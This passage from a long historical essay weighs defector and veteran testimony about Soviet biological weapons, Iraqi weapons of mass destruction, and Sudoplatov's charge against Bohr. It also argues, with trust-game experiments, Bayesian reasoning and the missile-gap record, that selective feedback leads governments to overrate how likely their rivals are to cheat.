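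Papers from inside the Kremlin have since confirmed the main claim. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) describes the files on biological weapons kept by Vitalii Kataev, whose notes on missiles Podvig used. The files show ministers arguing, a few weeks after Pasechnik left, about how much to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

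On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the military industries, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo on the programme. As quoted in the University of Maryland slides, the memo acknowledged that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had 12 "recipes" and the means of using them. In September 1992 Russia admitted the violation in a joint statement with the two Western governments. Western teams then visited some of the sites and found what they had expected.

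The same papers show that any witness could usefully have spoken for only a few people. Hoffman finds that Zaikov gave his president a very selective account. Leitenberg counts four people who knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons", using talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. Shevardnadze later hinted at the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying is always unproductive. This admission is easier to believe because it did him no credit.

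The Independent reported that Alibek's account agreed with Pasechnik's, but this is weaker support than it looks. Both men came from Biopreparat, and Alibek had helped deliver the Soviet reply to the Western protest of 1990, so he knew roughly what Pasechnik had already told the West. The Kremlin papers and the site visits are better evidence because neither depended on what a defector said.

Some of Alibek's other claims have been disputed. He said the Soviet Union had fitted biological warheads to the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, but Leitenberg reports that this claim was missing from his original debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. Alibek also suggested that Soviet troops had used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against the Germans at Stalingrad in 1942, before he was born. Leitenberg calls this spurious. The American Prospect reported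 that some American intelligence officials doubted parts of his testimony, which had grown since the early 1990s. But senior officers and government scientists believed what he said about smallpox, because he could describe the industrial process in technical detail and other evidence supported him. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. That may be fair, since his job had given him a wider view than Pasechnik's, but it is also the kind of claim that Holloway warns about.

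Honest witnesses can mislead because they saw nothing. An American professor who spoke fluent Russian was living in Sverdlovsk during the April 1979 anthrax outbreak and noticed nothing extraordinary, according to the National Security Archive. His account strengthened the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson's doubts about the American charge that a military plant had caused the outbreak, though the charge was correct. A small leak could kill people downwind without a visitor elsewhere in a large city hearing of it.

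The largest gap concerns what the weapons were for. Leitenberg and his co-authors interviewed many former participants, but most were laboratory scientists and their managers. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, points out that almost nothing is known about how the Soviet military meant to use the agents, and that Leitenberg's team could describe only two weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer. The people who might know worked for the Defence Ministry, whose three main institutes Western teams never got to inspect. The intended target is also unclear. If Alibek was wrong about the SS-18, the United States is a less likely target, and Leitenberg thinks, by elimination, that Europe is the most probable.

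### Why Moscow broke the convention

Any judgement about Soviet restraint depends a good deal on whether the Soviet leaders cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating too. The idea has some basis. From the mid-1960s until 1971, the United States used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false information about its biological weapons. After President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, this included the claim that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

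Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were doing the same. Their superiors told them so, and Alibek accepted it until December 1991, when he joined a delegation that inspected suspected American sites. Before he left, according to The New York Review of Books, his chief told him to come back with evidence of American weapons whatever he saw. He found none. The order suggests that his chief did not already have such evidence.

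These witnesses are probably sincere, but they report what their employers wanted them to think. Leitenberg's later slides are more sceptical about the American deception than the 2012 book. Neither the available Politburo documents nor the surviving accounts of the decision to start the new programme mention it, and none of Leitenberg's informants had heard of it. Zaikov did claim in a 1990 memo that the Americans were cheating, but he wrote it long after the decision, to a president who was asking awkward questions.

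Leitenberg gives more weight to two other motives. In 1971 four senior scientists wrote to the Central Committee, offering military advances through molecular genetics, and he thinks they mainly wanted money for their field. The other motive was that a country that cheated would have the weapons to itself, because the United States had meanwhile destroyed its own stocks.

The programme is therefore strong evidence that Moscow would sign a ban without inspections and break it for as long as nobody could check. It is weaker evidence of how Moscow would have treated a ban with inspections. The original British draft of the convention provided for verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators dropped those provisions. By November 1986 the Politburo was setting a timetable for destroying its biological stocks, because a treaty on chemical weapons seemed likely to bring foreign inspectors.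 But the military won repeated extensions, and advanced research never stopped.

In 1961 Moscow offered a full nuclear test ban without inspections. Its conduct over biological weapons is good reason to doubt that it would have kept such a promise where cheating was easy, although a nuclear explosion is harder to hide than a fermenter in a vaccine plant.

### Two Iraqi witnesses

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors spent years trying to find out whether it had complied. Two defectors offered answers, which investigators could check after the American-led invasion of 2003.

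Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's military industries before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Two weeks later he talked for about three hours with the chief UN inspector, Rolf Ekeus, and two colleagues. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the conversation. The other witness, code-named Curveball, was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi who asked for asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

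| | Hussein Kamel | Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself | German officials say he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone do so |
| Gain | Sympathetic treatment abroad and a cleaner record | Asylum and, by his later account, Saddam's fall |
| Checkable detail | Sites, names, hidden launchers and the people who knew where they were | Trucks and factories, which his former boss denied |
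| Separate support | Some, from earlier inspections | Hearsay |
| Cost | Weakened the case against a government he wanted to bring down | None |

Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical, missile and nuclear weapons but had kept missile blueprints and production moulds. He also said that the Special Guards were hiding two launchers as a first step towards making missiles again. He was right on the main point. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles, only scattered old chemical shells, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

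Hussein Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons deserved more weight than it got. He told Ekeus that he meant to work against the regime in public, and hidden stockpiles would have served that purpose much better than destroyed ones. Suppose a defector in his position would report the destruction 70 per cent of the time if it had happened and 15 per cent of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then about 4.7, which raises a prior of 30 per cent to two in three. The figure should not be much higher, because he also had a motive to make the claim. He had run the weapons industries but told the inspectors that he had taken no part in any of the regime's wrongdoing, and having ordered the destruction helped him look responsible. He was less reliable on intentions. He said that Baghdad had been planning to invade Kuwait and Saudi Arabia until he left, and that his own public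 statements were holding it back.

Democracy Now! found that President Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, had both cited Kamel before the war as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. According to the transcript, however, Kamel had said that Iraq had destroyed its biological and chemical weapons. He had also said that it was hiding what it would need to rebuild some of them. Iraq had largely complied with the demand to disarm but lied about its past programmes, so its secrecy looked like cheating to outsiders.

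Curveball would have failed most of the six checks if anyone had applied them firmly. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados 2007) sets out how his claims reached Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Only one American official had met him, and that official worried that he might be an alcoholic and wasn't sure he was who he claimed to be. He spoke in English and Arabic, and American analysts read his statements after they had been translated into German and then into English. The Germans refused to hand over the original transcripts or to certify what he had said. Several of them told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had exaggerated his claims (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*). But by his own account, in DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel*, the Germans had also kept taking him seriously after his former boss contradicted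 his story and he retreated from it. In 2011, RFE/RL reported, he admitted to the Guardian that he had lied, saying he had seen a chance "to fabricate something to topple the regime".

Thousands of Iraqis were seeking asylum in Europe in those years, and officials interviewed them. One of them was likely to tell a story about secret weapons whether or not there were any, so until someone had checked a detail, the story was almost no evidence that the weapons existed (its likelihood ratio was close to one). CIA analysts had already used the story in a formal estimate, which gave them a stake in its being true. Prados describes a view at the Defense Intelligence Agency that a source is sound if his information fits the other material. A fabricator who has read the newspapers can pass that test, because his story will match what analysts already believe.

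CIA officials later gave conflicting accounts of the warnings about Curveball. The night before Powell's speech, the agency's director, George Tenet, spoke by telephone to Tyler Drumheller, who ran its European division. Drumheller says he warned Tenet against using Curveball, but Tenet remembers only asking for a phone number. Tenet's deputy, McLaughlin, has said he did not know that Curveball's information was probably fabricated and would never have allowed its use if he had, while other officials recall spreading the doubts. All of them were describing events from only a few years earlier in their own agency, and their reputations were at stake.

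### Sudoplatov's charge against Niels Bohr

Pavel Sudoplatov was 87 when he published *Special Tasks* in 1994, nearly 50 years after the atomic spying he described in it. As a lieutenant general in Stalin's security service, he had headed a department that handled atomic intelligence from September 1945 to October 1946. He alleged that several leading scientists of the American bomb project, including the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, had knowingly given secrets to Moscow.

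Sudoplatov wrote that the first Soviet reactor would not start, so in November 1945 his department sent a young physicist, Yakov Terletsky, to see Bohr in Copenhagen. In Sudoplatov's account, Terletsky showed Bohr a drawing, and Bohr pointed and said, "That's the trouble spot." Sudoplatov called the meeting essential to starting the reactor.

Two months after Sudoplatov's memoir appeared, the original report surfaced in Moscow. Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, had sent it to Stalin in 1945, and a typed note on it names Sudoplatov as the official who drew it up. It contains Terletsky's questions, Bohr's answers and an assessment by Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. The physicist Yuri Smirnov compared these with the memoir for the Cold War International History Project.

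The report mentions no broken reactor. Kurchatov's colleagues began building their first reactor only in 1946, and it started without trouble that December. Bohr's answers hardly went beyond the Smyth Report, the American government's account of the bomb project, published in August 1945. He told his visitors that he had never seen an American plant. Kurchatov assessed the answers in half a page and found one theoretical remark worth following up.

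Beria was reporting to Stalin on an operation by his own men, so he had every reason to play up a success. If Bohr had rescued the reactor, Beria would surely have said so. Documents written to please a superior are usually suspect, but this one is convincing because it claims so little.

Sudoplatov's story had also grown. When he petitioned the party in 1982 to clear his name, he claimed that information from Bohr had helped to repair an accident at "one of the Soviet nuclear projects". He added the reactor and the drawing later. He also got other details wrong, such as dating Bohr's visit to a student festival in Moscow to 1957 or 1958, when it took place in 1961. Each error is minor on its own, but readers could have used them to judge how good his memory was.

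Some of his former colleagues in Russian intelligence told a journalist that their files confirmed the story. A London newspaper read the 1945 report as proof of it. The historian Vladislav Zubok explains that the intelligence officers carried technical data without understanding it, while the physicists who could judge its value knew little about how it had arrived. Smirnov had worked in the Soviet programme, whose physicists had an interest in playing down what they owed to spies, but he relied on dates and published texts that anyone can check.

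Terletsky also misremembered a point closer to the question of restraint. In the 1945 report, Bohr urges international control of atomic energy in all countries as the only defence against the bomb. Nearly 30 years later, Terletsky recalled him saying that every country should have the bomb, Russia above all. Terletsky made this error even though he had been in the room and had helped to write the report. The report is imperfect too, because he and the interpreter spent a day reconstructing Bohr's answers from memory, but it is still much better evidence than a recollection from nearly 30 years later.

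### Interviews with Soviet planners

Between 1990 and 1994 an American defence contractor, BDM, interviewed former Soviet generals, analysts and weapons specialists for the Pentagon. The second volume of *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains their testimony. They included Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, and Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on its war planning. The interviewers also questioned American officials such as Harold Brown, so readers can compare the two sides' memories of the same years.

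According to History News Network, the study's main finding was that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. Brezhnev is said to have trembled at the 1972 exercise. According to the National Security Archive, officers had just told him that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry.

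These men had far better access than most defectors, but they had motives too. The National Security Archive calls them "unhappy Cold Warriors", and generals who had spent their lives preparing for nuclear war were unlikely to describe themselves as the aggressors. Most of them would probably say "We were afraid of you" even if it was not true. Those who attributed the size of the arsenal to the weapons industry, another of the study's findings, were also blaming someone else.

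Kataev's papers support the soldiers' claim about industry. He worked on the industrial side, and his papers led Podvig to much the same conclusion. Self-interest cannot explain why the soldiers' account and the industry's own records agree on the industry's share of the blame. The papers also give some support to the claim about fear, because they show how much Moscow spent on surviving an attack. But Stalin's bomb programme showed that a frightened government is not necessarily willing to accept restraint.

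According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Onsite Finding Aid* (2014), John Hines interviewed Danilevich five times between December 1990 and December 1994. The Soviet Union broke up during that period, so a historian can compare what Danilevich said while he still had a state to defend with what he said afterwards. Claims he made in all five interviews are more trustworthy than those he made only in the last. Akhromeyev died in August 1991, so all his testimony predates the collapse.

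### Seating former adversaries together

An interviewer working alone often cannot tell when a witness is wrong. In the late 1980s the American scholar James Blight and his colleagues developed critical oral history, which brought former decision-makers from opposing sides together with historians and declassified documents. If a participant misremembered a meeting, another person who had attended might be there to correct the account, with the minutes available to check.

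The best-known meetings concerned the Cuban missile crisis. In Havana in January 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, said that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons in 1962 and that their commander had authority to use them against an American invasion. Documents that came out later confirmed the weapons, in larger numbers than Gribkov had given, but not the authority. The Soviet Defence Ministry had drafted an order granting it, but the minister had not signed it, and during the crisis Moscow told the commander not to use the weapons without its permission. So even a planner with first-rate access was wrong about what the leaders had decided.

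At a 1994 meeting in the American state of Georgia, former Soviet officials explained why Brezhnev had rejected an American offer in March 1977. Cyrus Vance, President Carter's secretary of state, had gone to Moscow to propose deeper cuts in long-range nuclear weapons than the two sides had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974. The officials said Brezhnev had overcome resistance from his own military to reach the Vladivostok limits and regarded the new proposal as going back on a deal. If so, his refusal is weak evidence of whether he would have accepted deeper cuts from a president who had first confirmed the old terms. The officials had a reason to make the refusal look sensible, but their explanation is somewhat more credible because the two governments signed a treaty in 1979 built on the Vladivostok limits.

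Bringing former enemies together cannot make them agree about blame. In Hanoi in 1997, McNamara told his hosts that both governments had missed chances to end the Vietnam War early. They replied, in effect, that only Washington had missed them. Officials who had won after enormous losses were unlikely to say in front of one another that a deal might have prevented many of those losses. Retired officials may be franker in private, when nobody from their own side is listening.

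Hindsight is harder to correct for than self-justification in the testimony of former officials. Those who gave their accounts after the Cold War knew that it had ended without a nuclear war and that the Soviet Union had lost. A Soviet general who came to admire Gorbachev's arms agreements may sincerely remember having always favoured something like them. Documents help to check his memory only if they include something he wrote at the time.

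Testimony is hardest to weigh when it concerns an offer that nobody made. No American president proposed a mutual ban on multiple warheads in 1968, while Soviet leaders were still arguing over their strategy. A retired Soviet planner cannot remember whether Moscow would have agreed, because Moscow never had to decide. He can only infer an answer from the same evidence a historian has, and he has more pride at stake.

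A retired general's "yes, we would have signed" should barely change an estimate of whether his government would have accepted a ban. Interviewers do better to ask about things that happened, such as whether anyone in the General Staff studied a ban, who asked for the study, what the design bureaus said about it, and who read it. If the general recalls a study's author and the month it was written, an archivist can look for it.

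## Why being cheated is noticed and a needless race is not

When nobody offers restraint, governments miss the chance to learn how the rival would have responded, and retired planners have no response to remember. Because of this selective feedback, the record built up over decades includes the cases of too much trust but omits most cases of too little. Anyone who learns from that record will tend to become too suspicious, even if nobody lies to them.

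### Learning from strangers

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested the effect in a laboratory. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, they gave 120 participants €7.50 each and asked whether they would keep it or hand it to another person. If they handed it over, it grew to €30, which the other person could share equally or keep. Participants watched short videos of 56 people and made this choice about each one.

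Participants expected 52 per cent of the people in the videos to share, but 80 per cent did. An honest partner doubled the participant's money and a dishonest one took it, so handing it over paid off on average if more than half the partners were honest. At 80 per cent, handing over €7.50 returned €12 on average.

The experimenters varied what participants found out, as Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe in their 2025 chapter *Trust as a personal resource*. Some learned every partner's decision, some learned it only when they had handed over the money, and some learned nothing. PsyBlog reports that those who always got feedback raised their estimate to 71 per cent and handed over the money about 70 per cent of the time. The other two groups did not notice that they had been too pessimistic.

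The 2025 chapter says that full feedback eliminated the bias. The abstract of the original article, *Why So Cynical?* (2010), says only that feedback reduced it, which fits the figures better because 71 is below 80. The abstract also reports that participants were just as pessimistic when paid for accurate estimates, so they were not merely trying to sound worldly.

People who got feedback only after trusting did not improve, even though they must have seen that most of the people they trusted shared the money. They may have credited their own skill at reading faces and gone on believing that the people they had turned down would have cheated. Government officials can make the same mistake when a rival keeps the few treaties it is offered, by crediting their own care in choosing which to offer.

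Both students and executives show this pessimism. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report 51 runs of the game at seminars for senior executives of an international bank, and in every run the executives underestimated one another by at least 15 per cent.

### From strangers to governments

The 80 per cent figure is no use for judging Moscow or Beijing, because it describes people with a few euros at stake and no history of threatening each other. Fetchenhauer and colleagues also report that trusting people's incomes grow faster in societies with few murders and generous citizens, but not in those with many murders and little generosity. Two nuclear powers in a crisis are probably more like the second kind of society.

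People in the laboratory also trust more than their own expectations justify, though governments may not. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer revisit two earlier studies in which participants put the chance of getting their money back at 45 and 59 per cent respectively. To risk the money on a plain gamble, the same people wanted a 62 and 75 per cent chance of winning. By those answers, only 30 per cent should have trusted their partner, but 64 and 56 per cent did. The psychologists think this is because people are reluctant to insult a stranger by doubting their character.

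This politeness depends on how people see the situation. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with both players choosing at once, cooperation fell from 63 and 56 per cent to 31 and 36 per cent. Other people who read the instructions said this game reminded them of poker and chess. An arms race surely looks more like poker than doing a friend a favour. If so, governments trust less often than laboratory participants and get even less feedback.

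Committees may make this worse. In *Trust between individuals and groups*, Kugler, Bornstein and colleagues found that groups of three, discussing their decisions face to face, were less trusting than individuals but just as trustworthy. A cabinet that behaved like these groups would distrust another cabinet without good reason.

However, Dunning and colleagues mention that fewer partners honoured trust when the decision to trust was kept completely private. A ban that nobody can check is a similar private promise, and the Soviet Union broke one with its biological weapons programme.

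As in the laboratory, missing feedback stops people from correcting their estimates, but whether those estimates start out too low depends on the rival.

### How a race conceals its cost

Cheating can usually be traced to a particular time and a responsible party. Even the Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban, which stayed secret for many years, ended in an official admission. The cost of a race is spread over many years, and no single year's budget looks like a disaster. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues at the Brookings Institution estimated in 1998 that the United States had spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons since 1940, in 1996 dollars, or roughly $100 billion a year. The country would have spent part of that under any plausible treaty, and nobody can say how much.

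Some officials have treated wasted money as the only cost of a needless arms buildup. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) recalls Richard Perle, later an assistant defence secretary, arguing that the United States should build up its arms if Soviet intentions were in doubt. If the Russians turned out to be peaceful, Perle reasoned, the worst that could happen was that the United States would waste money. Perle was describing the views of his employer, Senator Henry Jackson, but Jervis thinks he shared them. The argument leaves out the security dilemma, in which even a peaceful rival arms in response.

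Peace during a race is also easy to misread, because people tend to credit the weapons. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023) explains that it is hard to tell an attack that weapons deterred from one that the other side never planned. Suppose ten years without an attack are 99 per cent likely if the rival never meant to attack, and 90 per cent likely if it did but weapons held it back. Ten quiet years then raise the probability that it never meant to attack from, say, 30 per cent to about 32. They are almost no evidence either way, and they count slightly against the view that the weapons kept the peace.

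The rival's reaction misleads people even more. In 1950 American troops advanced through Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said China would not intervene, because its leaders understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene. Jervis writes that American leaders were sure China had nothing to fear, so they could explain the attack only by unremitting Chinese hostility. They did not take it as a sign that they had misjudged how their advance looked from Beijing.

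In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model a rival that is either "bad", and always acts aggressively, or "normal", and prefers mutual restraint. An aggressive act always looks aggressive, but a peaceful one sometimes does too. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to be normal, and that it misreads a peaceful act one time in five. After a single act that looks hostile, even if it was peaceful, Bayes' rule lowers that probability from 80 to 44 per cent.

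When misreadings are rarer, each one does more damage. With one misreading in twenty, the same act cuts the estimate to 17 per cent, because the government has less reason to suspect a mistake. The government then races. The rival, which had held back and does not know it was misread, sees an unprovoked build-up and concludes that the government is bad. Once both are racing, neither can learn from the other's conduct whether it is normal or bad. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap. They find that two normal sides can fall into needless conflict with substantial probability even when misreadings are extremely rare. If each side can see how the other has read its actions, however, two normal sides eventually learn to trust each other.

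The result depends on the strong assumption that each side cares only about the present round and never takes a risk in order to learn. Real governments sometimes take such risks. In an earlier model, from *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), people who inherit a long enough spiral conclude that it probably began by mistake and is weak evidence about the other side, so they try cooperating again.

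Cooperative acts attract less attention than hostile ones. Jervis points out that American leaders drew few conclusions when Moscow signed the Austrian State Treaty in 1955, which ended the occupation of Austria, or when it withdrew its troops from Finland. Restraint in building weapons is also hard to show to a president, because there are no photographs of missiles that a rival did not build. Jervis wrote in 1988 that few analysts had remarked on the absence of a Soviet strategic build-up over the previous few years.

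The files have the same gap, since they contain every treaty the rival refused but nothing on those nobody proposed. A historian who counts refusals is counting only answers to offers that officials thought worth making. The count makes the rival look more willing than it was if officials made offers mainly when they hoped to succeed, and less willing if they made them mainly for show.

### The German atomic project

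Sometimes a government does find out that its rival was doing much less than it feared. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus. The following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard helped write, also mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. This was alarming because Germany might have been keeping the uranium for a bomb programme, but it might also have been hoarding every useful metal on the eve of a war.

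Germany did start a uranium project that autumn, under its army. In early 1942 the army decided that the work would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control of it. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later wrote that he had come away expecting nothing useful before the war ended. The American army took charge of its own country's project, the Manhattan Project, that same summer. It went on to cost about $2 billion and employ more than 100,000 people at once, while the German work remained spread over a few laboratories. Many Allied scientists believed they were racing Germany, but that race was over by about the time their side began building factories.

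British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that the Germans were doing only small-scale research. In November that year an American mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, learned from the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The following April the mission found the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

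The news from Strasbourg barely affected the American programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied, but hardly anyone else left. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first bomb test followed in July, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious atomic programme. By then the project had other justifications, including ending the war in the Pacific and the expected rivalry with Moscow.

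The race to build an atomic bomb before Germany was not needless in the sense used here, because Germany was not a willing rival. Nobody offered Hitler a ban, and it is hard to imagine him keeping one. Some writers have argued that Heisenberg and his colleagues held back on purpose. Most historians doubt it, partly because British officers secretly recorded the captured scientists' astonishment at the news of Hiroshima. Even if a few of them had held back, that would have been a private choice and not a policy Berlin had accepted.

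### The missile gap

In the early 1960s, Americans could again compare their fears with the facts. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, describes the episode in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The first American forecasts of when Moscow would have a working force of intercontinental missiles, made between 1954 and early 1957, were nearly right. Later forecasts went wrong after the Soviet Union first tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Garthoff calls the reaction "somewhat panicked".

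| Forecast made | American forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 to 1957 | 700 to 800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 at most |
| June 1961, Air Force alone | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Reached in 1971 |

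The intelligence services disagreed about why Soviet testing of the long-range missile stopped for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the missile must be working and already in production. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought, correctly, that the engineers had run into trouble. Satellite photographs settled the disagreement during 1961. Moscow had deployed only a handful of its bulky first long-range missiles and was waiting for a better one.

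John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in his first months as president he asked Congress to speed up two new missiles, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. The programmes kept going, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. In his San Francisco speech that year, McNamara said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He added that the 1961 decision had still been justified, given what he knew then.

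McNamara's defence is reasonable for the spring of 1961 but harder to apply to the years after the photographs. Continuing to build at that pace was a new decision that needed its own reasons.

During the missile gap, the Soviet Union built few missiles because its leaders were waiting for a better one, not because they had accepted restraint. Within a decade they had as many as the Air Force had feared. The photographs did show that Washington had time to offer a limit on missile numbers while the Soviet force was still tiny, although Moscow would have had good reason to refuse a freeze that left it with a handful of missiles against a much larger American force.

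### Bias or sound caution

An official can defend these overestimates by saying that the two errors are not equally bad. If being cheated means losing a war and a needless race means paying higher taxes, a sensible government will race even against a rival that is probably willing to accept restraint. A government can work out how likely that willingness must be before holding back is the better bet.

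Let *C* be the cost of being cheated, compared with having raced as well. Let *N* be the cost of a needless race, compared with restraint on both sides. If *p* is the probability that the rival would hold back, then holding back loses (1 − *p*) × *C* on average and racing loses *p* × *N*. Holding back is the better bet only if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *N*)

With *C* at 90 and *N* at 10, the threshold is 90 per cent. In the trust game, both costs were €7.50, so the threshold was 50 per cent.

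The basic model in Acemoglu and Wolitzky has the same rule in different notation. They set the payoff to mutual restraint at 1 and to mutual conflict at 0. A side that races alone gets *g*, and a side that holds back alone gets −*l*, so *C* is *l* and *N* is 1 − *g*. They add that a rival willing to keep a mutual limit may still race if it thinks the other side is likely to cheat. The *p* in the formula is therefore the chance that the rival would hold back, which may be lower than the chance that it is willing to keep a mutual limit. Inspections and written terms can narrow the difference.

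A high threshold is sound caution if the costs are right, but selective feedback hides *N*. Suppose that *N* is really 30, which lowers the threshold to 75 per cent. A government that thinks *N* is 10 and judges its rival 80 per cent likely to hold back will expect to lose 18 by holding back and 8 by racing, so it will race. Its true expected loss from racing is 24. Its estimate of the rival was good, but it raced wrongly because it left out part of its own costs.

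The missing 20 could easily be a small chance of a disaster. If a race carries a 0.2 per cent risk of an accidental war, and that war would be a loss of 10,000 on the same scale, the expected loss is 20, and it will not appear in any budget. A race against an unwilling rival carries the same risk, so racing is less attractive there too, and *C* falls from 90 to 70. The threshold is then 70 per cent.

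Estimates of *C* can also be wrong, especially if the agreement would be inspected. Suppose the loss from being cheated is 90 if nobody notices but only 20 if inspectors catch it early, and they catch it four times in five. The average loss is then 34, and with *N* at 30 the threshold falls to 53 per cent. Officials who use the *C* of an uninspected ban to judge an inspected one will turn down good agreements. But where one hidden breach could decide everything, as with a bomb in Hitler's hands, *C* is so large that hardly any estimate of the rival's willingness to accept restraint would justify holding back. By that reasoning the Allies were right to start the Manhattan Project, although the argument had lost its force by the end of 1944.

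The formula also helps to tell caution from bias. Caution belongs in the threshold, so analysts who also shade their estimate of the rival count it twice. With *C* at 90 and *N* at 10 again, suppose the evidence makes the rival 95 per cent likely to hold back. An analyst who reports 85 per cent out of caution tips the decision towards racing. Racing loses 9.5 on average, whereas holding back would have lost 4.5.

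According to Garthoff, American analysts leaned towards the most plausible bad case in their estimates, because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster and an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. Presidents and defence secretaries then added a margin of their own. Garthoff also finds that analysts almost never considered that Soviet plans might depend on what the United States did, including how it responded to their estimates.

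Fetchenhauer's group has studied whether pessimism about strangers is a similar habit of playing safe. According to a conference summary, Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, one proposed explanation is that people underestimate others to avoid costly mistakes. This might explain why someone keeps the €7.50, but not why people still guessed low when the experimenters paid them for accuracy, so at least part of the pessimism was a mistaken belief.

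Caution cannot fully explain the missile gap either. All the services had the same reasons to fear a surprise attack, but the Air Force consistently forecast far more Soviet missiles than the Army and the Navy. The Air Force would operate the new American land-based missiles, and the other two services competed with it for money. This does not prove that anyone slanted a forecast, but forecasts that match a service's budget interest deserve less weight than ones that go against it.

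States have underestimated their rivals as well as overestimated them. Garthoff lists American underestimates of Soviet military spending, manpower, medium bombers and uranium production in the 1950s. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 1960s forecasts with what Moscow later built, and found that most of the forecasts of intercontinental missiles had been too low. Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he admits that nobody has a fair sample, because scholars study conflicts much more than peaceful relations. He also notes that those who wanted to appease Hitler misread him completely.

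### Ways to count the hidden error

Old intelligence estimates are the easiest place to start, since many are now public and include forecasts of what the rival would have by a certain date. Abbott Smith, a senior official in the CIA's estimates office, wrote a critical review of the 1950 to 1957 estimates as the missile scare was beginning. A collection published by the CIA also lists a 1976 evaluation of ten years of strategic estimates and a 1989 evaluation of forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces.

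A forecast of "up to 500 missiles" gives the top of a range, so the fair way to score such forecasts is by how often the truth fell inside the range. Five forecasts that rest on one wrong assumption about Soviet factories are closer to one mistake than to five. It also helps to record how late a forecast came true, because a force that arrives five years after the predicted date leaves time for talks. Garthoff observes that the CIA's early forecasts of when Moscow could be ready for war usually put the danger one and a half to two years ahead, and the date kept moving later.

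Forecasts of intentions are harder to score. Jervis warns that if someone calls an outcome 90 per cent likely and it does not happen, the judgement may still have been right. A long series of forecasts avoids this problem. If an office calls ten rivals 80 per cent likely to be aggressive and historians later find that only three were, so poor a result would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if the forecasts were sound. But even open records may not settle what a rival intended, so scorers will mostly grade forecasts of weapons. An office that overestimated a rival's missiles may still have judged the rival's intentions correctly.

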